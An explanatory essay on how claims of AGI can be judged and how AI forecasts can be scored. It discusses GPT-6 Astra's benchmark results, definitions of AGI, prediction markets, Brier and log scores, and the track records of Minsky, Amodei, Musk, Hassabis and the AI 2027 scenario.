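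Astra's 99.9 percent score was misleading mainly because of what people compared it with. OpenAI's launch table put it next to 7.8 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test in the standard set-up, without the kind of software Astra used. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained how much Sol gained from such software. Tripling 7.8 percent gives about 23 percent, so Astra's improvement was still very large, but smaller than the table suggested.

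Neither score would establish that Astra is an AGI. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and after testing Astra it wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's puzzles have fixed rules and a definite goal, which many real jobs lack.

Astra did worse on tests that look more like jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks), and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench (tasks resembling office work). 吴 concludes that Astra still often fails when a process is long and its goal is vague.

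These lower scores are weaker evidence against AGI than they look, because OpenAI's tables don't include human scores on the same tests. Astra also more than doubled Sol's 18.1 percent on AutomationBench, so the gap may not last. But in OpenAI's own table, three of Anthropic's models scored higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. If Astra's breadth made it an AGI, those models probably were too, and Anthropic had not announced an AGI era.

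### The written criteria

Several organisations had written down what would count as AGI before Astra appeared. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The LEAP panel's definition is stricter and more precise, and the forecasting site Metaculus has two lists of practical tests. Hassabis has proposed a single test in physics, and ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns.

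| Criterion | What the AI must do | Who decides | Systems of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Not stated | Probably not met; key evidence missing |
| LEAP panel | Beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than 5 times the cost | A majority of the panel | Almost certainly not met |
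| Metaculus, general AI | Pass a hard Turing test, build a model car, answer exam questions and write programs | Demonstration, developer's statement or committee of three | Not met; question still open |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass an easier Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and explore an old video game | Much the same | Three of four tests reportedly passed, by different models |
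| Hassabis's Einstein test | Derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911 | Not stated | Existing leading models can't take it fairly |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Not stated | Shown only in small puzzle environments |

The charter's definition leaves a lot to interpretation. "Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the money people earn, and the definition doesn't exclude physical work. OpenAI's GDPval test would help, as it covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. But EconoTimes (2026), a financial news site, notes that the launch announcement gave no GDPval score for Astra. Without one, the best public evidence is narrower, and it suggests that the definition hasn't been met. For example, OpenAI reported that its agents completed fewer than half of research tasks lasting two to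 four hours.

LEAP's definition is demanding partly because of the word "every". An AI that beat the best lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it were a mediocre editor. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people get better at using AI. That is sensible, but by the 2030s judges won't be able to test professionals as they were in 2025 and will have to rely on whatever records of their work survive.

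The cost limit gives very different results for different tasks. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Astra solved 98 percent of them for less than $3 each on average, far less than a day of an expert's time costs.

Astra was much more expensive than people on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it, so at most about $17.78. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. If it had covered all 135 games in the benchmark, that would have been $139 per game, nearly eight times the human price. It covered only some of them, so the real ratio was higher. Solving these puzzles isn't anyone's job, but the result shows that an AI can be cheap at expert work and still exceed LEAP's limit on games that ordinary people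 play for fun.

To meet the criteria of Metaculus's general AI question, a single unified system must pass four tests. It must hold a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio while judges try to expose it as a machine, and it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions. It must also score at least 75 percent in every subject of a large exam and 90 percent on average, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-style programming problems on the first attempt. Current models could probably manage the exam and the programming, but there is no well-known demonstration of the full conversation test or the car assembly. The question was still open in early December 2026, and Metaculus users expected it to resolve around 2030.

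A developer's "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria would also be enough. Brockman did not say that Astra could do all four things, but if he had, the question might have resolved without anyone seeing Astra assemble a model car.

The weaker Metaculus question has a different problem. It could stay open for years for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports an assessment by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that models had passed three of the question's four tests by February 2026. GPT-3 had passed the language test, GPT-4 the mathematics exam and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. But the rules require a single system to pass all four, and they allow fewer than ten of the mathematics exams in its training data. Training data taken from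 much of the web very probably includes more than that, and companies rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to check.

Hassabis's test, as Kanchwala describes it, is to train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Today's leading models were trained on many explanations of the theory, so the test requires a new one. Far less text survives from before 1912 than current models are trained on, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training data. A success would not count as evidence if even a few later documents had slipped into that data.

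Even a perfectly run Einstein test would be a poor test of human-level AI, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. It is better as a test of whether AI can produce a deep new theory. Astra's physics results don't show whether it can, since people had written the problems and knew each had a checkable answer.

ARC Prize's definition depends on learning, and the evidence on how well AI models learn is mixed. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of puzzle levels. But earlier in 2026, Epoch AI had several leading models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times. It gave them the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes. The models hardly improved, and stayed far below an expert human score of 20 out of 21. They were older than Astra, so repeating the experiment with current systems would be valuable.

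### Tests

A fixed test has a great advantage: its author writes it before knowing which systems will pass. But systems keep passing tests without having the ability the tests were meant to detect. GPT-3, for example, passed a language test that requires common sense to tell which of two things a pronoun refers to. Researchers once hoped that only a machine with a real understanding of everyday life could pass it, yet GPT-3 could not hold a sensible conversation for long.

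The first ARC test, Chollet's original set of puzzles, is a similar case. Metaculus's question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) resolved on 20 December 2024, when an AI reached that score on the test. Eight months later, Chollet still thought AGI was about five years away.

A specialised program can score well on a puzzle test without being able to do most people's jobs. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent, using an open-source program that was built for the competition and can run offline. This is higher than Astra's score in the standard set-up, although the competition used different puzzles.

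A test can also become useless quickly. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz cited scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 as evidence that AI still had far to go. Less than six months after the test's release, Astra, using OpenAI's software, had nearly reached the maximum score.

Google DeepMind has tried to make testing broader with a March 2026 framework that, as 吴 explains, divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including memory, attention and social understanding. Testing all ten would make it much harder for an AI to pass by being good at one thing. Testers would use unpublished questions and compare each AI with a representative sample of people. But DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests of five of the abilities, which suggests that the framework is still incomplete. Someone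 would also have to decide whether an AI that beat most people at nine abilities and failed the tenth was an AGI.

### Panels

Experts can consider evidence that no test designer thought of and discount a test that turned out to be too easy. LEAP will rely on a vote of its own members. Metaculus can refer the decision to a committee of three people, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. Replacing one person on so small a committee could change the result.

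A panel vote measures what experts believe, which may lag well behind what AI can do. LEAP's members also have a stake in the result, because they would be judging an event whose date they had predicted. A member who had predicted 2050 might be slow to accept in 2030 that AGI had arrived. Anonymous voting wouldn't remove this bias, but having different people forecast and judge would help. It would also help to ask the judges to name in advance a few tasks that would change their minds if AI could do them.

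### Markets

Polymarket, a prediction market, lets people bet on whether OpenAI will announce by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* reproduces the rules, which require only a statement by an official representative, so a false announcement would count as much as a true one.

Even an announcement can be ambiguous. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" sounds like an announcement from an official representative of OpenAI, but he avoided saying that the company was formally declaring AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which put the probability at 12 percent in early June, notes that the market relies on several sources and has no rule for choosing between them if they disagree. Alexander (2026) complains more generally in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that tricks in the resolution criteria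 often decide questions on prediction markets and Metaculus.

Employees may also know what their company is about to announce. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, Drew describes companies scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information. Such bets could make the market's price more accurate, but as a guide to the company's publicity plans more than to its technology.

Another possibility is to ignore announcements and wait for changes in wages, employment or company profits. These would be good evidence that AGI had arrived, because it is hard to fake AI doing most of an economy's work, but they could come years after the technology. Job losses can also be mistaken for a sign of AGI if firms cut staff during a recession or because they expect AI to improve.

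### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a strong financial reason to define AGI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from disputing the claim.

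Press reports in late 2024 described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that AGI would mean systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. Profit is much easier to verify than intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a popular chatbot that was nowhere near AGI, and an AGI might earn little if competitors had one too. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This removed the conflict of interest, but the panel would still need a definition of AGI.

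OpenAI never had to use one. Miller (2026), in *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI*, reported the end of the AGI agreement in April 2026, and Brockman confirmed in September that the term no longer had any contractual effect. While the clause was in force, declaring AGI would have started a dispute over a lot of money, so OpenAI would have needed to be fairly sure of its case. By the time Brockman welcomed the AGI era, he didn't have to prove to anyone that it had arrived.

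## How can one person's prediction be scored?

Someone who gave AGI a 50 percent chance by some date is neither right nor wrong when the date passes, so a fair score has to depend on the probability as well as the outcome. Forecasters also shouldn't be able to improve their score by stating a probability they don't believe. The Brier score and the log score meet both conditions.

### The Brier score and the log score

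The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A perfect log score is zero, and worse scores are more negative.

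Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives it 10 percent. A reader initially trusts both equally.

| Outcome | Brier score, A | Brier score, B | Log score, A | Log score, B | New odds on A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | 0.25 | 0.01 | −1.00 | −0.15 | 5 to 9 |
| AGI by the end of 2027 | 0.25 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −3.32 | 5 to 1 |

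A reader can update the odds that A is a better guide than B by multiplying them by the probability A gave to the outcome, divided by the probability B gave to it. A gave a 50 percent chance that AGI wouldn't come and B gave 90 percent, so if it doesn't come, the odds are multiplied by 5/9. A reader who began at 3 to 1 in favor of A would end at 15 to 9 and still think A the better guide. The log scores contain the same information, since each bit of difference between them changes the odds by a factor of two.

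If AGI does not arrive, B looks much better than A, but the odds between them move only a little because A also thought that outcome quite likely. AGI's arrival would move the odds much further, because B had nearly ruled it out. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by July 2027, which Greenblatt restated as a 50 percent chance, and his own forecast of 6 percent are a real example. If such AI does not exist by then, the odds shift by 94 to 50 in favor of Greenblatt's view. If it does, they shift by 50 to 6, or more than 8 to 1, in favor of Anthropic's.

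Forecasters get the best expected result under both scores by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30 percent, and says so, expects a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Saying either 10 or 50 percent instead would raise the expected score to 0.25, which is worse.

The Brier and log scores differ most for near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If AGI arrives by a date when one person gave it 1 percent and another gave it 0.01 percent, their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1. Their log scores are −6.6 and −13.3 bits, which reflects the 100-fold difference between their probabilities. The log score is better for comparing people who call something nearly impossible, though a single wrong forecast of zero gets an infinitely bad score.

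Neither score can show from one event whether a forecaster is calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's 70 percent predictions come true about 70 percent of the time, but a single event either happens or doesn't. Even twenty predictions give limited evidence, because if a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes twenty independent predictions at 70 percent, there is still about a one in five chance that fewer than 12 or more than 16 will come true. AGI can first arrive only once, so evidence of a forecaster's calibration has to come from their other predictions, which may require different skills.

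### How little a quiet wait proves

People often treat each year without AGI as a failed prediction by those who expected it soon. The simplest way to check whether that is fair is to assume that each forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year. If a forecaster's median is m years away, the chance that AGI has not arrived after t years is 0.5^(t/m). A four-year median then implies about a 16 percent chance of arrival each year, and a twenty-year median about 3.4 percent.

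| Years without AGI | Probability under a four-year median | Probability under a twenty-year median | Ratio | Credence in the four-year view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 10% |

Two years without AGI should barely change anyone's mind. Even after eight years without it, someone who began undecided should still give the four-year view a one in four chance of being right.

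Real forecasts are rarely this flat. Someone who put 80 percent on AGI arriving in the next two years would have given only a 20 percent chance to two years without it, and the ratio against the twenty-year view would be about 0.21 instead of 0.76. Two years without AGI therefore count heavily against people who were confident of a particular year, and only lightly against those who said "perhaps in four years, perhaps in fifteen". Large improvements in AI during those two years would also be evidence, and could easily outweigh a ratio of 0.76.

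### Scoring a whole range of dates

A forecaster who gives a probability for every year has in effect made a separate forecast for each deadline, such as AGI by the end of 2025 or by the end of 2026. One way to score the whole distribution is to average the Brier scores for all the deadlines. Statisticians call this average the ranked probability score.

The table covers the seven year-end deadlines from 2025 to 2031. It compares the invented forecast from the first section, which had a median of 2029, with a constant-chance forecast made at the same time, which had a median twenty years away.

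| Outcome | Average score, median 2029 | Average score, twenty-year median |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives during 2029 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| No AGI by the end of 2031 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The alternative is to use the logarithm of the probability given to the year in which AGI arrived as the score. This is simpler, but it ignores near misses. Someone who was sure of 2028 and someone who was sure of 2060 would score equally badly if AGI came in 2029. Averaging over deadlines gives the first person credit for being close, which seems right for a forecast that people use to plan.

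Until AGI arrives, a grader can score only the deadlines that have passed. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the invented forecast, which gave 3 and 13 percent for its first two deadlines, will score 0.0009 and 0.0169 on them, both very good. Its remaining probabilities then have to be rescaled, because they add up to only 87 percent. The 18 percent for 2027 becomes 18 ÷ 87, or about 21 percent. That figure follows from the original forecast, so a forecaster who disagrees with it should publish a new forecast with a new date. The grader keeps both forecasts and scores each for the period when it was in effect.

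### Minsky's three to eight years

The best-known failed prediction of AGI appeared in Life magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978, there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Other researchers reportedly thought this too optimistic and estimated fifteen years.

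The prediction failed, but it may not have been Minsky's. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, found that Minsky had denied the quotation as soon as it appeared and was still calling it "made up" in a 1997 book. The article is unreliable in other ways. It misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also imagines Shakey exploring the moon for months, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. One of Shakey's builders said the team had never demonstrated it for Darrach.

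Minsky may still have said it, since people do deny embarrassing remarks. But the attribution is too doubtful to count against him, and he made a better-documented prediction that we can grade instead. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, that was wrong too, though by less than the prediction the magazine attributed to him.

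Minsky later said that he had really agreed with John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing this view before 1981. A range that wide is also nearly useless as a forecast, because almost nothing that happens in a human lifetime could count against it.

### Amodei's two to three years

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked when AI would reach "something kind of human level". Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour or so of conversation, "could happen in two or three years", which meant August 2025 to August 2026.

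Amodei added that this might not be the point at which AI could take over most AI research or change how the economy works. He also said the main thing that could prevent what he predicted was a slowdown for safety reasons, either by the companies or through government restrictions. His prediction excluded most of what people mean by AGI, although the exchange is easy to quote as a failed AGI forecast because the question mentioned human level and his answer gave a date.

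Amodei's forecast probably came true for the event he actually described. When Patel spoke to him again in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei*, Patel told him he had been right. Patel still felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work. His verdict was informal, and nobody seems to have run the obvious test, in which educated judges talk to a model for an hour and report anything that a well-educated person would have handled better.

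Even if Amodei's forecast was right, it has no definite score, because "could happen" isn't a probability. His Brier score would be 0.09 if he meant 70 percent, but 0.49 if he meant 30 percent, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get for saying 50 percent.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made his most disputed forecast on 10 March 2025. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he describes a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and says "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He adds that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The first deadline was therefore 10 September 2025, but he did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

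| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | Grade at the six-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| All code, in any company | About 40% | Missed |
| Code that any company puts into use | 20–25% | Missed |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared code | About 50% | Missed |
| The same, on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Met |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Nearer 90% than 50% | Unclear |

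The first two estimates are the weakest. The Information, a technology news site, got them by asking Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which relied on industry surveys and gave the forecast an F. The other three come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in October 2025 and based partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. To be charitable, its author interpreted the forecast as applying only to Anthropic. A reader in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* doubted that this was the charitable reading, because companies that write routine software might use AI even more.

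Redwood Research also gives the forecast a rough log score. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and perhaps a 65 percent chance of coming true by the six-month deadline. Amodei therefore gave about a 35 percent chance to the forecast missing that deadline, as it did, so he loses 1.5 bits. A sceptic who had given the forecast a 20 percent chance of coming true by then would have lost only 0.3 bits. The post's author, who had expected the forecast to fail, estimated winning "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, or slightly more than a factor of two in the odds. This win is hypothetical because the author hadn't published a full forecast beforehand.

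The forecast looks more accurate if it is allowed more time. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. He was promoting his own product and didn't explain how he had counted. But if both he and Redwood Research were about right, the company passed 90 percent between one and five months late. A writer at the technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be writing 90 percent or more of all new code by March 2026.

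Being a few months late matters less when a grader scores several deadlines. Suppose Amodei's forecast implied a 65 percent chance of coming true within six months and 90 percent within twelve, while a sceptic gave 10 percent and 30 percent. If Anthropic's code fell short of the forecast at six months but met it by twelve, Amodei's average Brier score would be 0.22, slightly better than the sceptic's 0.25. He would score much worse than the sceptic if the six-month deadline, September 2025, were the only one.

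Even if AI does write 90 percent of lines of code, that share is a poor measure of how much programmers gain. If people keep writing 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 for programs that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90 percent even though it has replaced none of their work. Amodei himself told Patel in 2026 that the share of lines was a very weak criterion.

### Musk's end of 2025

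In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. This forecast is easier to grade, because it is hard to find a reading on which it came true. He can't have meant that AI would know more facts than any person, because that was arguably already true when he spoke.

He gave no probability either. If he meant 80 percent, his Brier score is 0.64, and the odds favouring him over a sceptic who said 5 percent are multiplied by 20/95, or roughly 1/5. If he meant only that it was as likely as not, his score is 0.25 and the odds are multiplied by about 1/2.

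### Does the date recede?

A forecaster can avoid being wrong by postponing the predicted date whenever it gets close. This can be tested by plotting each predicted arrival date for AGI against the date of the forecast. The line is flat if the prediction stays the same, rises by one year per year if the forecaster always says "three years away", and falls if the predicted date moves earlier.

| Forecaster | Stated | Forecast | Implied arrival | Middle of the range |
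|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | December 2025 | – |
| Musk | January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 | December 2026 – December 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Amodei | March 2025 | 2–4 years | March 2027 – March 2029 | March 2028 |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | 1–3 years | Early 2027 – early 2029 | Early 2028 |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | 5–10 years | March 2030 – March 2035 | September 2032 |
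| Hassabis | June 2026 | 3–5 years | June 2029 – June 2031 | June 2030 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2–3 years | October 2028 – October 2029 | April 2029 |

Hassabis's predicted date for AGI clearly isn't receding, since the middle of his range moved 41 months earlier over 19 months. It didn't move earlier every time, though. 澎湃新闻 reports that earlier in 2026 he had repeatedly said AGI was three to five years away, so when he gave the same window in June, the implied dates were a few months later.

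The forecasts Hassabis made in March 2025 and October 2026 don't overlap. The 2026 forecast's window closes in October 2029, and the 2025 forecast's window opens in March 2030. If AGI arrived in mid-2029, only the 2026 forecast would be right, and if it arrived in 2032, only the 2025 forecast would be. Someone could quote a correct Hassabis forecast in either case, so a grader has to score both.

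Musk's predicted date moved between one and two years later in 21 months, about as fast as time passed or a little slower, though two forecasts show only a weak pattern. Muehlhauser collected forecasts by the mathematician I. J. Good that span a longer period. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would begin designing ever better machines in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had moved 16 years later in eight years.

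Amodei's line is almost flat for what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", which is roughly the same as powerful AI, but the plot leaves out his confidence. In March 2025 he put it at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". In early 2026 he told Patel that one to three years was "more like a 50/50 thing", with 90 percent for ten years. So he became less optimistic even though his dates barely changed. The newer statement is easy to score because it amounts to 50 percent by early 2029 and 90 percent by early 2036.

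A forecaster can keep pushing back the date in good faith. Someone who believes AGI is equally likely to arrive in each coming year, with a median wait of four years, should still say "four years" after two years without it, because the wait doesn't change the chance for each future year. But each four-year window that passes without AGI is evidence against their forecast. They gave only a one-in-eight chance to three such windows passing in a row, and should probably have changed their mind well before the third one ended.

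### Half marks for half a prediction

Many predictions combine several claims, so a prediction can be partly right. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, which its authors grade in the next edition. A prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition counts as "partial" and earns half a point. Through the 2026 edition, the authors had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a score of 48 percent counting only hits or 57 percent with the half points.

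The rule for counting partials matters most for the latest set. The ten predictions made in 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses, which gives 20 percent if partials count as misses and 45 percent if each counts as half a hit. One of the partials was that opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm and sway certain elections in 2026. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the opposition had become a campaign issue, but it came out before the November vote, so "pending" would have been a better label for the claim about elections.

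Half points can also reward adding likely claims to a prediction. Suppose a bold prediction has a 20 percent chance of coming true, so it earns 0.2 points on average. Now add an unrelated claim that is 90 percent likely. The chance that both come true is only 18 percent, but the chance that exactly one does is 74 percent, so the average score rises to 0.18 plus half of 0.74, or 0.55. The combined prediction earns nearly three times as much as the original, even though it is less likely to be true. Splitting a prediction into its parts and giving each a probability removes the problem.

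State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every grade, so readers can check them. Some grades look generous. One prediction graded as a hit was that small models would match the best score on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters. The model cited as evidence scored 89.53 percent against 90.88, with about a fifth of the parameters. Under the report's own rule, that should be a partial.

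The authors reasonably say that a coin toss is the wrong comparison for their record, because they mostly predict unusual events. But they give no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48 percent is impressive. They also say they write every prediction with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but one of the nine open predictions on their scorecard reads, in full, "AGI 2027," which gives no threshold for what counts as AGI.

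### Who keeps the score

The way a grader words the test can change the verdict. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes his advice much more directly than his forecast, which was about how well machines would perform. Hospitals can keep hiring radiologists even if software reads some scans better. A fair grade would require comparing the accuracy of radiologists and software in 2021.

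A score also depends on which predictions are chosen. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven predictions and judged one correct, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site collects the most prominent public predictions, which people tend to notice because they are extreme. Its one hit in five is therefore a poor guide to how often AI forecasters are right.

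Selection can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are. If twenty people each name a different year from 2027 to 2046, and AGI arrives in that period, one of them will be right even if none of them knew anything, and that person will get much of the attention afterwards. The State of AI Report's page of successes lists eleven predictions, ten of them correct, but it also gives the full tally at the top, which few forecasters do.

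Investors, customers and recruits may respond to a company leader's forecast long before anyone can score it. In October 2025 Amodei said his forecast about code was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams". Redwood Research argues that he had an incentive to imply that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. It recommends trusting the company's precise written claims over his casual remarks. It also worries that harsh grading will teach leaders to say nothing specific, and promises to praise those who make clear short-term predictions.

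The amount of computing power a company buys can't settle how confident its leader is in a forecast, though it may reveal more than what he says. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected a "country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei answered that the technology could arrive on time and the revenue one to five years later. If he ordered $1 trillion of computing a year and Anthropic's revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt. He could therefore sincerely believe in short timelines and still buy cautiously.

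## What can be checked before the predicted date?

People can check a detailed scenario before its predicted date because it also describes the years in between, though nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2027 until that year is over. AI 2027 predicts benchmark scores, company revenues and amounts of computing power for 2025 and 2026. If the scenario's later events are going to happen on time, most of these predictions should come true on time too. Kokotajlo and colleagues made the scenario concrete partly to "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right".

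Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, checked it in detail in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026. They ask whether events are roughly following the scenario or going in a different direction. If events are following it, they estimate how fast and move the scenario's remaining dates to match.

### The pace multiplier

A pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means a quantity is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as predicted.

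OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. The company was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so the multiplier is roughly 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

If a quantity hasn't reached the predicted level yet, a grader can compare the distances instead. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, for a multiplier of about 0.19. (Both sums are simplified. The group's own calculations are in a public spreadsheet.)

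| Quantity | Prediction for 2025 | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | Behind |
| 80% time horizon for coding | The curve from the group's 2025 model | Almost exactly as predicted | 1.04 |
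| The same | The curve on the group's published graph | Shorter than predicted | 0.66 |
| AI's speed-up of software research | A rise from the early-2025 level | About the level the group had assumed for early 2025 | Far behind |
| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest training run | Mostly on pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the graph the group published in 2025 mistakenly showed horizons growing faster than its own model predicted. The higher grade is the better test of the model, but the lower grade, 0.66, seems fairer for the public forecast, since readers saw that graph.

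The low grade for AI's speed-up of research doesn't show that progress has been slow since early 2025. The AI Futures Project explained that AI 2027 came out before METR published its trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI tools. The group later decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, but it still measured progress from that estimate. Suppose it had assumed a speed-up of 1.3 in early 2025 and predicted 1.5 by the end of the year, when the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. AI's contribution would have grown by exactly the predicted amount, but the grade would be zero because the final figure only matched the starting estimate.

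### One scenario, several averages

To get a single figure, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the multipliers within each category, such as computing power, and then took the mean or median of those averages. The results ranged from 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, which they summarised as about 65 percent. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

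The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. In a hypothetical case, those seven are exactly on pace (a multiplier of 1), and the other eight, spread over four categories, each have a multiplier of 0.53. The average over predictions is then (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.53) ÷ 15, or 0.75, and the average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.53) ÷ 5, or 0.62. Both are close to the real averages.

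Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the average across categories, because they are fairly sure how much computing power companies will have and much less sure what AI will be able to do with it. That seems right, since seven predictions about computing power all depend on the same chip orders and data centres and are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. But giving every category the same weight is also arbitrary, because a company's valuation has much less to do with the arrival of AGI than the speed-up of AI research does.

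The group was grading its own work and had to make many such choices. In February, at least, it chose the less flattering method, as the other would have raised its grade by ten points or more. How the grade changed afterwards is less clear. In July the group added a note to the article putting the pace at about 75 percent, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging.

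Some of that rise came from changes to the list of predictions. By August the group had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very slow SWE-bench result, and its computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. It had also split the speed-up of research into separate figures for public and internal AI. Old deadlines become less informative, but a grader who changes the list can't tell how much of the rise is due to faster progress. Reporting results for both the old and new lists would solve this.

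Some of the rise was certainly real. AI 2027 puts the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, already more than the $55 billion the scenario gives for the end of the year. He considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, though he relies partly on the forecasters' own grade of 70 to 90 percent.

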